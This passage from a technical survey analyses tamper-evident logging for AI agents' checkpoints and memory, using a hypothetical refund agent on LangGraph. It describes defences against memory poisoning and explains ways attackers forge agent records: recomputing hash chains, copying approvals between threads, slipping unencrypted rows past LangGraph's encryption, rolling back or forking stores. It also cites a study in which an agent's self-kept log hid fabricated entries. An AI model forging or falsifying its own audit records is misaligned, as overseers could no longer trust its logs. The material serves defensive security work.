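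Suppose an attacker changes the proposed refund in C3 from $80 to $800 but doesn't update the `digest` column. C5 has its own copy of the amount, so this edit wouldn't change the payment, but it shows how a change in the middle affects the chain. The digests here are made up and only four characters long.

| Checkpoint | Stored digest | Digest recomputed after the edit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
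| C1 | 3fa1 | 3fa1 | Match |
| C2 | 9c04 | 9c04 | Match |
| C3 | 71be | a49c | Mismatch |
| C4 | e2d8 | 06f3 | Mismatch |
| C5 | 5b67 | b812 | Mismatch |

The first mismatch is at C3, where the edit was. The later digests are wrong too, because each depends on the one before it. If the attacker also replaced C3's digest with a49c, the first mismatch would move to C4.

Inserting a row causes a similar failure. The attacker can add a row between C3 and C4 and give it a correct digest, since they can read 71be and compute the next value. But C4 now follows the new row and has moved from position 4 to 5, so its stored digest no longer matches. If the attacker instead swaps the identifiers of C3 and C4, the program finds C4's content in position 3, and verification fails there.

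Two experiments confirm that chains catch such edits. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a Python library that logs the steps of AI-assisted work. Its verification detected the tampering in all 2,000 random trials, which were split equally between edits, reorderings, deletions and insertions. Li (2026), in *Traceable World State*, changed, deleted, swapped or duplicated records in the middle of logs from 103 simulated robot runs. The chain exposed all 412 changes, while a plain log that checked only whether each line was readable exposed none. Neither experiment included an attacker who repaired the chain afterwards.

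Verification also takes longer than loading a checkpoint. LangGraph normally fetches only the newest row, but verifying the chain from its start means reading the whole thread. Nakrani's library verified 100,000 events in 1.21 seconds, which is fast enough for most agents. Li's prototype verified the entire log before every addition and took about 52 seconds to write 500 records one at a time.

### Recomputing the later digests

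The attacker who edited C3 knows the hash function, the positions and the contents, so they can compute the new digests just as the developer's program did. They can then write a49c, 06f3 and b812 into the `digest` column. Verification will produce the same three values and report no mismatch.

This attack requires write access to the changed record and every later one, which an editor has. At the speed Nakrani measured for recording, an attacker could rebuild a chain of 100,000 events in about four seconds. Changing the amount in C5 is even easier, because C5 is the last record and the attacker has to recompute only one digest. An agent that resumes from its newest checkpoint therefore relies on the record that is easiest to forge.

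An attacker could do the same to the version histories in ContextNest, the specification for document collections. ContextNest also keeps a log of checkpoints for the whole collection, which includes the latest hash from each document's history, so a rewritten history would no longer match the log. But Sulpovar and colleagues rely on the documents' hash chains to protect the log, and their procedure for rebuilding a lost log from the histories requires no secret. An attacker could rewrite a history and then use this procedure to produce a matching log.

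### A digest the attacker cannot change

A verifier can detect a complete rewrite of the chain if it has one digest that the attacker cannot change. Suppose the shop has kept C5's original digest, 5b67, outside the attacker's reach. The rebuilt chain ends in b812, so comparing the two digests reveals the change.

To pass that comparison, the attacker would need a different history that also ends in 5b67. *Post-Quantum-Resilient Audit Evidence for Long-Lived Regulated Systems* (2025) proves that finding one would break the hash function. For two histories of equal length, the proof works backwards from the shared final digest. If the inputs to the final hash differ, they are a collision. If they are the same, the previous digests must also be the same, and the argument moves back one record. Because the histories differ somewhere, it eventually reaches a collision. With the formula used here,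 histories of different lengths have different positions in their final inputs, so those inputs are already a collision.

One trusted digest therefore protects every record up to C5, but not records added later. If the attacker adds a forged C6 with a correctly computed digest, C5's digest is still 5b67, and C6 looks like the agent's next step.

A hash chain doesn't prevent anyone from changing a record, although people often call hash-chained logs "tamper-proof". Li calls the robot log "tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof", and adds that detecting a complete replacement requires something like a trusted final digest. Without one, even "tamper-evident" is too strong. Nakrani writes that a single file and the verification routine are enough for a reviewer to detect tampering, without an external service. This claim doesn't cover an adversary who controls the storage and recomputes the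 whole chain, because Nakrani's threat model excludes that case.

BioFirewall, which screens genome-editing plans written by AI agents, has an audit log with the same limit. Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) state that the log and its verifier are under the same administrative control. Someone with that control can shorten the log, because the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, or rewrite it from any point and recompute the chain. Ali and colleagues conclude that the chain detects accidental corruption and "unprivileged tampering but not a privileged rewrite".

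The word "unprivileged" could mislead, because anyone with write access to the records can recompute a chain. Checking the chain would detect tampering by someone who can't change the later entries or doesn't know about the chain, but not by an at-rest attacker with full write access. BioFirewall's threat model excludes this attacker by assuming that the adversary has no write access to the audit store. The software can accept a digest and an entry count kept elsewhere, and can compute the chain with a key, but the released version doesn't operate an outside store.

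*Hearsay* (2026), an assessment of the records kept by agent software, sets a stricter standard, under which a log is fully tamper-evident only if an outsider can check it against something the agent's own software did not write. This matters when that software is the source of a false record. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which an agent's software kept a chained log of its own activity. The chain exposed none of the 28 omissions and fabrications that the researchers introduced, while a log kept outside the software exposed all 28.

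### Fields outside the hash

Even a trusted digest protects only the data that went into it. If the developer hashes only the `checkpoint` column, an attacker can edit `type`, `metadata` or other data that LangGraph reads when it resumes T-17, and the hash chain will still verify.

| Data left out of the digests | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|
| `thread_id` | Swap the identifiers of T-17 and T-22, so that T-17 resumes from the other customer's approval |

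| Rows in `writes` | Change a node's saved output before LangGraph applies it |
| Values in `checkpoint_blobs` (PostgreSQL) | Change the message list without changing the checkpoint row |

Swapping T-17 and T-22 goes undetected if every thread's chain begins with the same h_0, because both chains remain complete. The `writes` table is harder to cover because LangGraph saves a node's output under C4 after saving C4. The developer could give each of these rows its own place in the chain.

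Developers sometimes deliberately leave data out of a hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an authorisation service for agents that records each tool decision in a hash-chained table. Each row's hash leaves out the columns holding the encrypted contents but includes a digest of the unencrypted contents. The chain therefore still verifies after staff erase old contents for privacy reasons, or after an attacker erases them. An attacker who replaced the contents would run a greater risk of detection, because someone could decrypt the replacement and check it against the digest.

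ContextNest's chain formula covers the content, version number, editor and edit time of each document version, but doesn't list the publication time. The procedure for rebuilding the checkpoint log sorts by publication time. Unless the content hash also covers this time, an attacker could edit it to change the order of events in the rebuilt log without breaking any document's chain.

### Records that encode to the same bytes

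A program has to turn each record into bytes before hashing it. Suppose it joins the refund amount and the order number without a separator. A refund of $80 on order 0412 and a refund of $800 on order 412 then both become `800412`. An attacker could change one record into the other without changing the digest, so checking it against a trusted copy would not reveal the change.

In *CATP*, Zhou (2026) found this problem in software that records which actions a coding agent's policy allowed. The test used two versions of a command that prints text. One version had a single item, "a b", and prints `a b` when run directly, while the other had two items, "a" and "b", and prints `ab`. The component that handled commands from Codex joined the items with spaces before hashing. This removed the difference between the versions, so they produced the same digest even though the hash function worked correctly.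 Zhou used artificial inputs and did not show that Codex could produce both versions in practice.

The remedy is a canonical encoding, a set of rules that gives each record exactly one byte form and never gives two different records the same form. ContextNest uses a JSON standard that fixes the order of fields and the format of numbers. JSON puts text values in quotation marks, so a colon inside an editor's name can't be mistaken for the colon between two fields.

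*enclawed* (2026), a security framework for personal AI assistants, sorts the field names in each log record before hashing it. It also replaces line breaks and other control characters in the text, because the log has one record per line and a line break inside a message could make part of the message look like a separate record. This replacement happens before hashing, so the bytes on disk are the same as the bytes that were hashed.

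### Merkle trees

Some logs combine a chain with a Merkle tree, which summarises a batch of records in one digest. For four records, a program hashes each record, then hashes the first two digests together and the last two together, and then hashes those two results together to get the root. Changing any record changes the root. To show that one record belongs to a batch of 100, a program needs about seven other digests from the tree instead of the other 99 records.

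Computing the root of a hash tree takes no secret either, so an attacker can rebuild a tree as easily as a chain. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) argues that a tree exposes changed, deleted and inserted entries, but each argument assumes that the verifier already has a trusted root. *Notarized Agents* (2026) adds outside witnesses who sign the root so that the log's operator can't silently replace it.

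### Agent Flight Recorder's test

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system that logs every action an agent takes. The system links the events in a hash chain, builds a Merkle tree over each batch of 100 events, and can publish a digest of each batch on a public blockchain. The paper measures what each of these layers detects.

The researchers created an artificial log of 10,000 events and attacked it at ten positions, eight spread evenly through the log and the last two. They edited events, deleted them, reordered them or created a fork, a second history that shares its beginning with the original. An ordinary log and a log with a fixed structure but no hashes revealed none of the attacks. The table shows at how many of the ten positions each remaining version detected the attack.

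| Attack | Chain | Chain and Merkle trees | Chain, trees and published digests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Delete | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Reorder | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Fork | 0 | 0 | 10 |

There were no false alarms. The chain alone missed edits and deletions of the last event. In this design, each event stores its predecessor's hash but not its own, so only the next event can reveal a change to it, and the last event has none after it. The 90% detection rate reflects the choice of ten positions, since the chain would catch an edit to any of the 9,999 events before the last. However, an attacker can choose to edit the last event, which is the one the refund agent resumes from.

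The Merkle trees closed this gap because the recorder saved a digest of every event in a batch when it completed that batch. The 10,000th event completed the hundredth batch. If the log had contained 10,050 events, the last 50 would have belonged to an unfinished batch, and the final event would probably have been exposed again. The saved digests help only if the attacker doesn't tamper with them.

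The forks are the closest test of the recomputation attack. Bindschaedler and colleagues produced each false history with a second recorder, so all its hashes were correct. Neither the chain nor the trees detected a fork at any position. Comparison with the published digests revealed all ten forks, because those digests were computed from the original history.

### The five test edits

Suppose the refund agent's new `digest` column covers everything LangGraph reads and uses an unambiguous encoding. The agent verifies all of T-17 before decoding C5, but has no trusted digest from outside the store. A careless attacker makes each test edit without computing new digests.

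| Test edit | Careless attacker | Attacker who recomputes |
|---|---|---|
| Changed amount | Detected at C5 | Passes with one new digest |
| Forged approval | Detected at C6, which has no valid digest | Passes with one new digest |
| Copied approval | Detected at the copied row, whose digest belongs to T-22's chain | Passes with one new digest |
| Deleted row | Passes, because C1 to C4 form a valid chain | Passes with nothing to recompute |
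| Old file | Passes, because yesterday's chain is complete | Passes with nothing to recompute |

If each row stored only its predecessor's digest, as in Agent Flight Recorder, even the careless change to C5 would go undetected. With either layout, an attacker who can insert rows and read C5 and its digest can compute a valid digest for C6 and add the row as if the agent had written it.

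## Keyed tags, signatures and authenticated encryption

An attacker can repair a hash chain because computing the hashes requires no secret. If the computation requires a key the attacker doesn't have, they can still change $80 to $800 in C5, but they can't compute a matching value to store beside it.

### What each method proves, and to whom

HMAC, the most common way to compute a keyed tag, hashes a message m twice with a secret key K:

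HMAC_K(m) = H((K ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K ⊕ ipad) ‖ m))

Here ‖ means concatenation of byte strings, ⊕ means bitwise XOR, and opad and ipad are fixed public constants. To check a row, a program recomputes the tag with the same key and compares it with the stored one. A match shows that someone with the key computed the tag over exactly this data. An outsider can't tell who that was, because anyone who can check an HMAC tag can also create one. If a reviewer denied approving a refund, the shop's tags would prove little to an auditor, since the shop could have made them itself.

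Someone who has only the public key can check a digital signature but can't produce one, so the auditor could check a reviewer's signature without trusting the shop. The auditor would still need the right public key. If the shop keeps its list of public keys in the same database as the checkpoints, an attacker can replace the reviewer's key with their own and sign false approvals that pass the auditor's check.

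Encryption hides data, but on its own it may not reveal changes. In some common modes, flipping a bit of the encrypted data flips the same bit of the decrypted data. The numbers 80 and 120 differ in two bits, so an attacker who knew where the amount was stored could change an $80 refund to $120 without decrypting the row.

Authenticated encryption with associated data (AEAD) prevents this by encrypting the data and computing a keyed tag in one operation. The tag also covers the associated data, which stays readable, such as a thread identifier that the database needs for searches. To decrypt a row, the program has to supply the same associated data. Decryption fails with an error if the associated data or the encrypted bytes have changed. Each encryption also needs a nonce, a value that the program uses only once with a given key. In some widely used schemes, repeating a nonce lets an attacker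 forge tags.

| Method | Who can create a valid value | Who can check it | Is the data readable in the store? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMAC | Anyone with the secret key | Anyone with the same secret key | Yes |
| Digital signature | The holder of the private key | Anyone with the public key | Yes |
| AEAD | Anyone with the secret key | Anyone with the same secret key | Only the associated data |

### Binding a row to its place

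Suppose the shop's developer adds a `tag` column to `checkpoints` and fills it with HMAC_K(encoded state). An attacker without the key can't change the amount in C5 or write a new C6, because they can't compute the tag for either.

The attacker can still copy the approval from T-22 into T-17. The copied row has the same encoded state as the original, so when the agent resumes T-17 and recomputes the tag, it matches the stored one. The agent then pays $150 on an approval for another customer. The attacker doesn't need the key because the agent already computed the tag for the original row.

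The developer can prevent this by including the row's place in the calculation:

tag = HMAC_K(thread, namespace, position, identifier, parent, type, metadata, encoded state)

Suppose the attacker copies the row again and edits its columns so that it fits after C5. The four-character tags in the table are made up.

| Input to the tag | When the agent saved the row | When the agent checks the copy |
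|---|---|---|
| Thread | T-22 | T-17 |
| Position | 5 | 6 |
| Parent | The fourth checkpoint of T-22 | C5 |
| Type | msgpack | msgpack |
| Encoded state | Approval of $150 | Approval of $150 |
| Resulting tag | 8d1e | 47b0 |

The copy still has the tag 8d1e, so the check fails. The thread alone would have changed the result. The other fields guard against other edits, such as giving C3 the largest identifier in the thread or changing the `type` label to select a different decoder.

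The program that checks the tag should compute it using the thread it asked for, T-17, not the thread value in the row. Otherwise, an attacker could use SQL injection to add the genuine row from T-22, unchanged, to the query's results, and the program would compute the matching tag, 8d1e, and accept the row.

### The keyed chain

A keyed tag can also include the tag before it, which turns separate rows into a keyed chain. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Does Not Compose*, use one in LoopHarness, a defence for agents that work through many tasks without supervision. LoopHarness keeps the agent's memory as a log in which record e_j, at position j, has the tag

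h_j = HMAC_k(j, e_j, h_(j−1))

where k is the secret key and h_0 is a string of zeros. LoopHarness also regularly saves an authenticated summary of the log, which includes its latest tag and its length. The proof that this design reveals tampering rests on four premises.

| Premise | What an attacker could do if it were false |
|---|---|
| Nobody can forge an HMAC tag without the key, even after seeing many valid ones | Tag any record they liked |
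| The agent and all untrusted sources are unable to reach the key | Recompute the chain, as with an unkeyed one |
| Different records always have different encodings | Replace a record with another that has the same tag |
| The saved summaries are append-only | Remove the newest records together with the summaries that cover them |

If an attacker without the key changes the log and the changed log still passes the check, there is a first position where it differs from the genuine log. Everything before that position is the same, so the previous tag is genuine. The record at that position is different, so by the third premise HMAC receives an input that the agent's software never tagged. The changed log has a valid tag there, so the attacker must have forged it, which the first two premises rule out.

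The proof also shows that an attacker who could change a log of n records undetected with probability p could forge a tag with probability at least p/n. So p is at most n times the chance of forging one tag. For a log of a million records, n is about 2^20, which makes little difference when each tag has 2^256 possible values.

The proof needs the fourth premise only for the case where records are deleted from the end of the chain, because a shortened chain is still valid, with or without a key. Records added since the latest summary are not protected against this deletion. LoopHarness saves a summary after each round of work, so at most one round is exposed.

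The argument also depends on using the key for only one log. If the shop used one key for all its threads, an attacker could swap the complete chains of T-17 and T-22, as they could with unkeyed chains. Adding the thread ID to every input, or using a separate key for each thread, prevents the swap.

In 200 test runs aimed at LoopHarness's memory protection, attacks succeeded 96% of the time with the protection off and never with it on. But the protection also blocks unapproved increases in a memory's trust level and limits which memories the agent rereads, so the result doesn't measure the effect of the chain alone.

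### Five hundred tampering trials

Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, tested a keyed chain directly. The chain protects a log of human decisions about whether a halted agent may continue. Fernandez created logs of ten entries, tampered with them in five ways, and repeated each 100 times:

- changing a value in a middle entry
- deleting the middle entry
- swapping the first two entries
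- replacing a tag with random characters
- forging the first entry's tag and copying the forgery into the second entry's record of the previous tag

Verification caught the tampering in all 500 trials. None of the five methods used the key, so mathematically they had effectively no chance of success. A random 256-bit tag is correct with a probability of 1 in 2^256, which no practical number of trials could measure. The trials are useful as a test of the software, because they would have exposed a program that left a field out of the tag or did not check the order. A few runs of each method would have tested this nearly as well as 100.

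Fernandez did not test the two attacks that a keyed chain is least able to detect: deleting the last entry and restoring an older copy of the log. The deletion tests always removed a middle entry. A test could also have moved a genuine entry between two logs that share a key.

### SMSR

Three systems apply keyed tags or signatures to agents' long-term memory. In the first, Sharma's proposed defence SMSR, a signing service computes an HMAC tag over each memory's text, the identifier of the session that produced it, and the time. When the agent searches its memory, SMSR discards every entry without a valid tag before the results reach the model.

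Sharma tested 15 questions about a fictional company's policies, such as its expense limits. When the attacker inserted false policies without tags, an undefended agent gave the attacker's answer in 93% to 100% of cases. A filter for suspicious wording reduced this only to 87% to 100%. With the tag check, no attack succeeded, and the agent still answered 90% of ordinary questions correctly, as it did without the check. As in Fernandez's trials, the attacks failed by design, because the attacker had no key. When a legitimate user planted the false policy through conversation, the service tagged it, and the attack worked as well as it had without the check.

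Sharma's attacker can only insert rows, and the formula leaves gaps against someone who can edit them. It doesn't include the memory's embedding, so an attacker could hide the refund rule from searches by changing only the embedding, and the tag would still match. The formula as printed also joins the three fields with no separator. If the software did the same, the text "Refunds need human review above $200" with session `0f3a` would have the same tag as "Refunds need human review above $2000" with session `f3a`. Even an attacker who can only insert rows could reuse a tag by re-inserting an old rule from a stolen backup with its original tag.

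### MutMem

*MutMem* (Saidi, 2026) describes a system that signs changes to each memory's importance weight, a number between 0.1 and 3.0 that affects how often a search returns the memory. The software adjusts the weight over time based on which memories were helpful. An attacker who raised the weight of a false rule could bring it into more conversations without changing its text.

In MutMem, a system account called the housekeeper uses its private key to sign every change to a memory's weight. The signature covers the customer organisation, the memory's identifier, the old and new weights, and the hash of a separate signed record of the change. The signed data begins with a fixed label for its purpose, so nobody can reuse the signature for another kind of record. MutMem converts weights to whole thousandths before signing because two programs might encode a decimal number differently.

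Unlike Sharma, Saidi assumes an attacker who can alter stored rows. In a separate test database, Saidi changed a recorded adjustment, a signature, a current weight and the record of which key was in use, and verification detected each change. The database also rejected attempts to reuse a signature for another memory or another organisation, the same kind of attack as copying an approval from T-22. Across 20 adjustments, signing and saving each one took a median of 4.9 milliseconds and about 966 bytes. These are one developer's tests of his own system on one machine, and he reports no timings for an unsigned version.

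MutMem's listed tests don't include deleting the newest adjustment and restoring the earlier weight. MutMem also runs one of its two verifiers inside the database, where an attacker with full rights could replace it. The other verifier is a separate program, which is more useful against such an attacker as long as it gets its public keys from outside the database.

### MemLineage

*Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) gives a signing key to each party that can write to memory, such as the user, the agent and each approved tool. The writer signs every field of an entry, including its identifier, text, time, trust level and the earlier memories it came from. When the agent retrieves the entry, the software checks the signature with the writer's public key and drops the entry if the signature is invalid.

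Ouyang and Hou compared the full system with a version that had only signatures and a Merkle log. Signatures stopped memories planted by a writer whose key was not registered. They didn't stop false memories that the agent accepted and signed itself, or that it wrote while summarising untrusted text. The full system stopped all three by also tracking where each memory came from. In six banking tests on a deliberately vulnerable setup, attacks succeeded every time, both without a defence and with signatures alone.

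These tests provide little evidence about detecting edited rows, because the threat model excludes attackers who write directly to the store. The signature should still detect such edits because it covers every field. The overhead was below a millisecond per operation, far less than a model call takes.

### LangGraph's encryption option

LangGraph includes `EncryptedSerializer`, which developers can add to a checkpointer. The ready-made version in LangChain's 2025 Python code encrypts with AES in EAX mode, a form of AEAD. It converts the state to msgpack, encrypts the result and stores it with the type label `msgpack+aes`. If an attacker changes one byte of the encrypted state, decryption fails before LangGraph decodes anything.

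With SQLite, the encryption covers the `checkpoint` column and the saved values in the `writes` table. The thread, namespace, identifiers, parent link, type and metadata stay readable, and the tag doesn't cover them. With PostgreSQL, LangGraph encrypts the values in `checkpoint_blobs` and `checkpoint_writes`, but saves the main checkpoint row as unencrypted JSON, including any plain numbers and strings in the agent's state. If the refund amount is a plain number, an attacker can change it to $800 with an `UPDATE`, even with encryption on.

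EAX accepts associated data, but LangGraph's code supplies none, so nothing ties an encrypted row to its thread. An attacker can copy the approval from T-22 to T-17 without being able to read it, and LangGraph will decrypt it because both threads use the same key. Supplying a custom cipher doesn't solve the problem, because LangGraph passes it only the bytes to encrypt, not the thread they belong to.

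The 2025 code also accepts unencrypted rows. If the type label contains no plus sign, the serializer sends the bytes straight to the ordinary decoder. This lets a shop turn on encryption without converting its old checkpoints, but it also lets an attacker write a false C5 in plain msgpack, label it `msgpack` and have LangGraph load it. Because the attacker can't read the encrypted original, they have to build the state from LangGraph's public format and the names of the agent's nodes and channels.

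Later releases may behave differently. A team can test its own version by turning encryption on, placing an unencrypted checkpoint in a test store and seeing whether the agent loads it. A developer could close both gaps by wrapping the checkpointer's save and load methods. These methods receive the thread identifier, so the wrapper can include it in a tag and reject any untagged row. The shop would have to tag its old checkpoints first, which would also give a valid tag to any forged row already among them.

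### Where the key is kept

A key gives no protection if the attacker can read it in the store, a backup or a configuration file. If the agent's process has loaded the key, a snapshot of the machine's memory also contains it, and anyone who can read the snapshot can forge tags. LangGraph's ready-made encryption reads its key from an environment variable by default, so the key is in the process from the start.

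An attacker who controls the agent's process can use any key it holds. Moving the key to a separate signing service or a hardware device prevents the attacker from copying it, but they can still ask the service to tag a false C5. Without a copy of the key, they can't create more tags once the shop has removed them, and the service's own log may show what they requested.

A program that checks HMAC tags needs the key or has to call a service that has it. If records are signed instead, the agent can check old ones using only a public key. This helps most when the agent has no reason to sign the data, such as a rule that only a manager may change.

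Sharma recommends replacing the key every 30 to 90 days, or at least weekly to limit the damage from a compromised signing service. In SMSR, a new key makes all earlier memories invalid. To keep them, an operator would have to verify each one with the old key and then tag it with the new one. Skipping the verification would give any forged rows valid tags.

### Approvals that the agent cannot sign

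The shop can limit the damage from a compromised agent by having the reviewer sign approvals. In Fernandez's design, the software assembles the evidence, a person adds a decision, and that person's private key signs both. An attacker who controls the agent can change the evidence or invent a decision, but can't produce the person's signature.

Fernandez applied nine kinds of tampering to each of 200 signed decisions, including changed evidence, forged signatures and a different person's name. The verifier rejected all 1,800. In another test, Fernandez registered the wrong public key for a person, and the person's genuine signatures then failed verification. That test doesn't cover the more dangerous attack, in which the attacker registers their own public key and signs with the matching private key. The design assumes that the software can't change the list of keys.

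A valid signature can also be reused. When Fernandez submitted the same signed decision 1,000 times within five minutes, a verifier that checked only the signature and its age accepted all 1,000, while one that also recorded the identifiers of earlier decisions accepted one.

For the refund agent, the reviewer could sign the thread, the order number and the amount, and the payment service could check that signature before it pays. An $800 refund that the reviewer hadn't signed would then fail even if an attacker controlled the agent and its checkpoint key. The payment service would also have to keep a record of used approvals that the attacker couldn't erase.

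### Checking before decoding

Because decoding can run an attacker's code, the agent has to verify a row's tag on the stored bytes before decoding them. AEAD enforces this order because decryption returns nothing until the tag matches. LangGraph removes that protection by accepting unencrypted rows, whose bytes reach the decoder unchecked.

MemLineage partly reverses the order. Its decoder checks the length and type of each field and rejects malformed entries before it verifies the signature. This is less risky than rebuilding Python objects because the decoder produces plain data, but the attacker's bytes still pass through a parser that might have flaws.

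The check also has to cover LangGraph's function for listing a thread's history, which decodes rows too.

### The five test edits

In the table, the attacker can edit any row and restore old copies but has no key. The table compares a tag over the encoded state alone, a keyed chain whose tags also cover each row's position, and LangGraph's encryption with SQLite, as of the 2025 code.

| Test edit | Tag over the state alone | Keyed chain with each row's place | LangGraph's encryption |
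|---|---|---|---|
| Changed amount | Detected | Detected | Passes if the attacker substitutes an unencrypted row |
| Forged approval | Detected | Detected | Passes as an unencrypted row |
| Copied approval | Passes | Detected | Passes |
| Deleted row | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Old file | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The keyed chain detects the first three edits because each requires a tag that the agent never computed. The deleted row and the old file still go undetected, as they did with the unkeyed chain, because every remaining row has a genuine tag. A longer key or a stronger algorithm would not change either result.

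## Rollback, deletion and the need for a reference outside the store

The deleted row and the old file both pass a keyed chain's check because each leaves the store in a state that the agent's own software once produced. Detecting either one requires information that the attacker can't restore to an earlier version along with the rows.

### The replay argument

Think of a check as a function V(S, K) that returns "accept" or "reject", where S is the complete content of the store and K is a fixed secret key. Suppose it accepted the refund agent's store yesterday evening:

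V(S_yesterday, K) = accept

Suppose an attacker replaces the store file with yesterday's copy. A check that uses only the file's contents and a key will accept the copy, because it accepted the same contents with the same key yesterday, when they were current. Changing the hash function, signature scheme or key length does not prevent this.

An integrity check cannot detect a rollback if the attacker restores everything the check reads, the key stays the same, and the check reads nothing outside the store. A defence against rollback has to make at least one of these conditions false.

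If an attacker restores only the old refund rule and another table holds an authenticated digest of all the rules, the rules no longer match the digest. But the attacker can restore that table too. LoopHarness has the same limit, because Wu and colleagues assume that nobody can remove its authenticated summaries of the log. If the attacker can roll back the files holding those summaries together with the log, the software finds an older log and an older summary that agree.

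The summaries also hold LoopHarness's count of risky actions, and the agent stops when this count reaches a fixed budget. LoopHarness deliberately leaves the count unchanged when it rolls back its own memory. However, an attacker who restored older copies of every file while the agent was stopped could still lower the count.

Changing the key gives some protection against rollback. In SMSR, for example, a copy made before the last key change fails verification, but with weekly changes, a copy up to a week old can still pass.

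### Clocks and counters

A check can also read something outside the store, such as a clock. If the agent includes an expiry time in every tag, set to one hour after it saves the row, yesterday's copy fails the check. A copy from ten minutes ago still passes, and could restore an approval that the reviewer has just withdrawn. The genuine T-17 also fails if the reviewer doesn't answer until morning. The agent could renew its tags while it runs, but they would expire during any outage of more than an hour. Anyone who can set back the server's clock can make an old copy valid again.

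The agent could instead remember that T-17 had five checkpoints and reject a version with four. This works between messages, when LangGraph rereads the thread. But the number is lost when the process stops, and the agent depends most on the store after a restart. If the agent saves the number in the store, the attacker can roll it back with everything else. Even a number kept in the process's memory can revert to an earlier value on a service such as E2B, which can include memory in its snapshots of a machine.

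Some security chips contain a monotonic counter, a number that software can raise but not lower. The agent could raise it at each save and include the new value in the saved state's integrity tag. If an attacker then replaced the state with an older copy, the copy's number would be lower than the chip's, and the agent's check after a restart would fail.

A counter of this kind belongs to one machine, so an agent that restarts on another server may not be able to read it. The counter also records only the number of saves, not their contents. If a crash interrupts save 6 and the agent then produces a different version with the same number, both versions have valid tags, and the counter can't show which is current. Storing a digest of the current version beside the number would identify it.

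### Shortened threads and forked copies

If an attacker deletes C5 and the output that led to it, T-17 looks exactly as it did before the agent saved C5. The replay argument therefore applies to a single thread as well as to the whole file, and the attacker doesn't need an old copy.

The harm depends on which checkpoints the attacker deletes. Without C5, T-17 waits for an approval it has already received, which mainly causes delay. But if the agent has paid the $80 and recorded the payment in a later checkpoint, deleting that checkpoint makes T-17 resume from C5 and pay again, unless the payment service recognises the repeated request. If the attacker deletes every row of T-17, no chain remains to verify, and the thread appears never to have existed.

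Restoring an old file returns every thread to an earlier state at once. Some users also want to restore an earlier state, and *ChronoMem* (2026) describes a system that returns an agent's whole memory to an earlier version on request.

An attacker who can choose which database each server connects to can create a fork by keeping two versions in use. Suppose they copy the database while T-17 is waiting at C4 and connect one of the shop's two agent servers to the copy. One reviewer rejects the refund through the first server. Another reviewer sees the request still open on the second server and approves it. The shop's own software writes both decisions and tags them with the right key. Neither copy is old, and each passes every check of its own content. Someone would have to compare the copies to discover that T-17 has two different fifth checkpoints.

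### How an anchor works

An anchor is a digest, count or counter kept where the at-rest attacker cannot change it. For a thread with a hash chain, it works as follows:

1. The agent saves C5 and takes the thread's identifier, its number of checkpoints and its latest digest: T-17, 5, 5b67.
2. It sends these three values to a place outside the store. This could be a public append-only log, a timestamp authority (a service that signs a digest together with the time), a blockchain or a separate server with its own administrators.
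3. Before anyone relies on the store, a verifier fetches the latest anchor and recomputes the digest of the first five checkpoints.
4. If the thread has fewer than five checkpoints, someone has removed part of it. If the digest differs, someone has changed it. If both match, the first five are genuine.

Whether a reference counts as outside the store depends on who can write to it. Li warns that an attacker who can replace a log and all its external checkpoints can compute a new, consistent chain. A digest on a second disk doesn't protect against a database administrator who manages both disks.

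The anchor also has to cover enough of the store. With a separate anchor for each thread, a verifier who has no list of threads wouldn't notice that T-22 was missing. The refund rule isn't part of any chain, so the thread anchors wouldn't cover it. The shop could solve both problems by anchoring a single digest computed over the latest checkpoint of every thread and all rows of long-term memory. That digest would change with every save in any thread.

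### CATP's log of 600 entries

Unless the agent publishes an anchor after every save, records added since the last anchor have no protection against deletion. Their number is the current length of the log minus its length at that anchor.

Zhou tested this with CATP, the software that records permission decisions for coding agents. The test used a log of 600 entries, with anchors saved when it had 200 and 400. Each anchor contained a Merkle root of all the entries up to that point. The table compares CATP's own verification of the chain with a check by an auditor who holds the 400-entry anchor.

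| Log presented to the verifier | Chain alone | Chain and 400-entry anchor |
|---|---|---|
| All 600 entries | Accepted | Accepted |
| Cut to 550 entries | Accepted | Accepted |
| Cut to 350 entries | Accepted | Rejected |
| 600 entries, with entry 100 changed | Rejected | Rejected |

The auditor rejects the log of 350 because it can't contain the 400 entries that the anchor covers. The log of 550 contains all 400 unchanged, so the auditor accepts it. An attacker could delete all 600 − 400 = 200 entries that the anchor doesn't cover. CATP's chain uses no key, so the attacker could also replace them with 200 false entries with matching digests, and only someone who had kept a signed receipt for one of the originals could prove the change.

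Anchoring every 200 entries limits the gap only if each anchor reaches the outside service and someone keeps it for later comparison. CATP prepares anchors but doesn't publish them regularly, so the shop would have to run its own publisher. Because Zhou designed publication never to delay a permission decision, the agent keeps working during an outage and the gap grows.

Preparing an anchor took a median of 0.17 seconds for 1,000 entries and 1.14 seconds for 50,000. The anchor was 191 or 192 bytes for every number of entries tested. Zhou did not measure the publishing step.

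Periodic anchors are more useful to an auditor who examines a long history than to an agent that resumes from its newest row. In the next table, the keyed chain also has anchors, and T-17 is at C5 when the attacker makes each test edit.

| Test edit | Last anchor at C3 | Anchor after every save |
|---|---|---|
| Changed amount | Detected by the tag | Detected by the tag |
| Forged approval | Detected by the tag | Detected by the tag |
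| Copied approval | Detected by the tag | Detected by the tag |
| Deleted row | Passes, because C1 to C3 are intact | Detected, because the anchor requires five checkpoints |
| Old file | Passes, because yesterday's T-17 already had C4 | Detected, because the anchor requires five checkpoints |

### ElephantAgent's protocol

Jin and colleagues' ElephantAgent compares the agent's state with an outside reference before every user request. Its Context Guard runs beside the agent in a hardware-isolated trusted execution environment. Its State Continuity Module is a ledger with several copies on other machines, each running in its own trusted execution environment.

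The protected state, C_t, consists of the descriptions of the agent's tools and its memory, where t is the number of the latest update. Memory here includes long-term instructions, the conversation transcript and selected files, such as the agent's notes. The guard converts all of this to an unambiguous encoding and computes one digest:

h_t = H(C_t)

The user approves the initial state, and the guard stores h_0 as entry 0 of a new ledger. The guard gives the ledger a random 128-bit label and reveals it only to the ledger service, which lets anyone who knows the label append entries.

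Each later request follows the same sequence:

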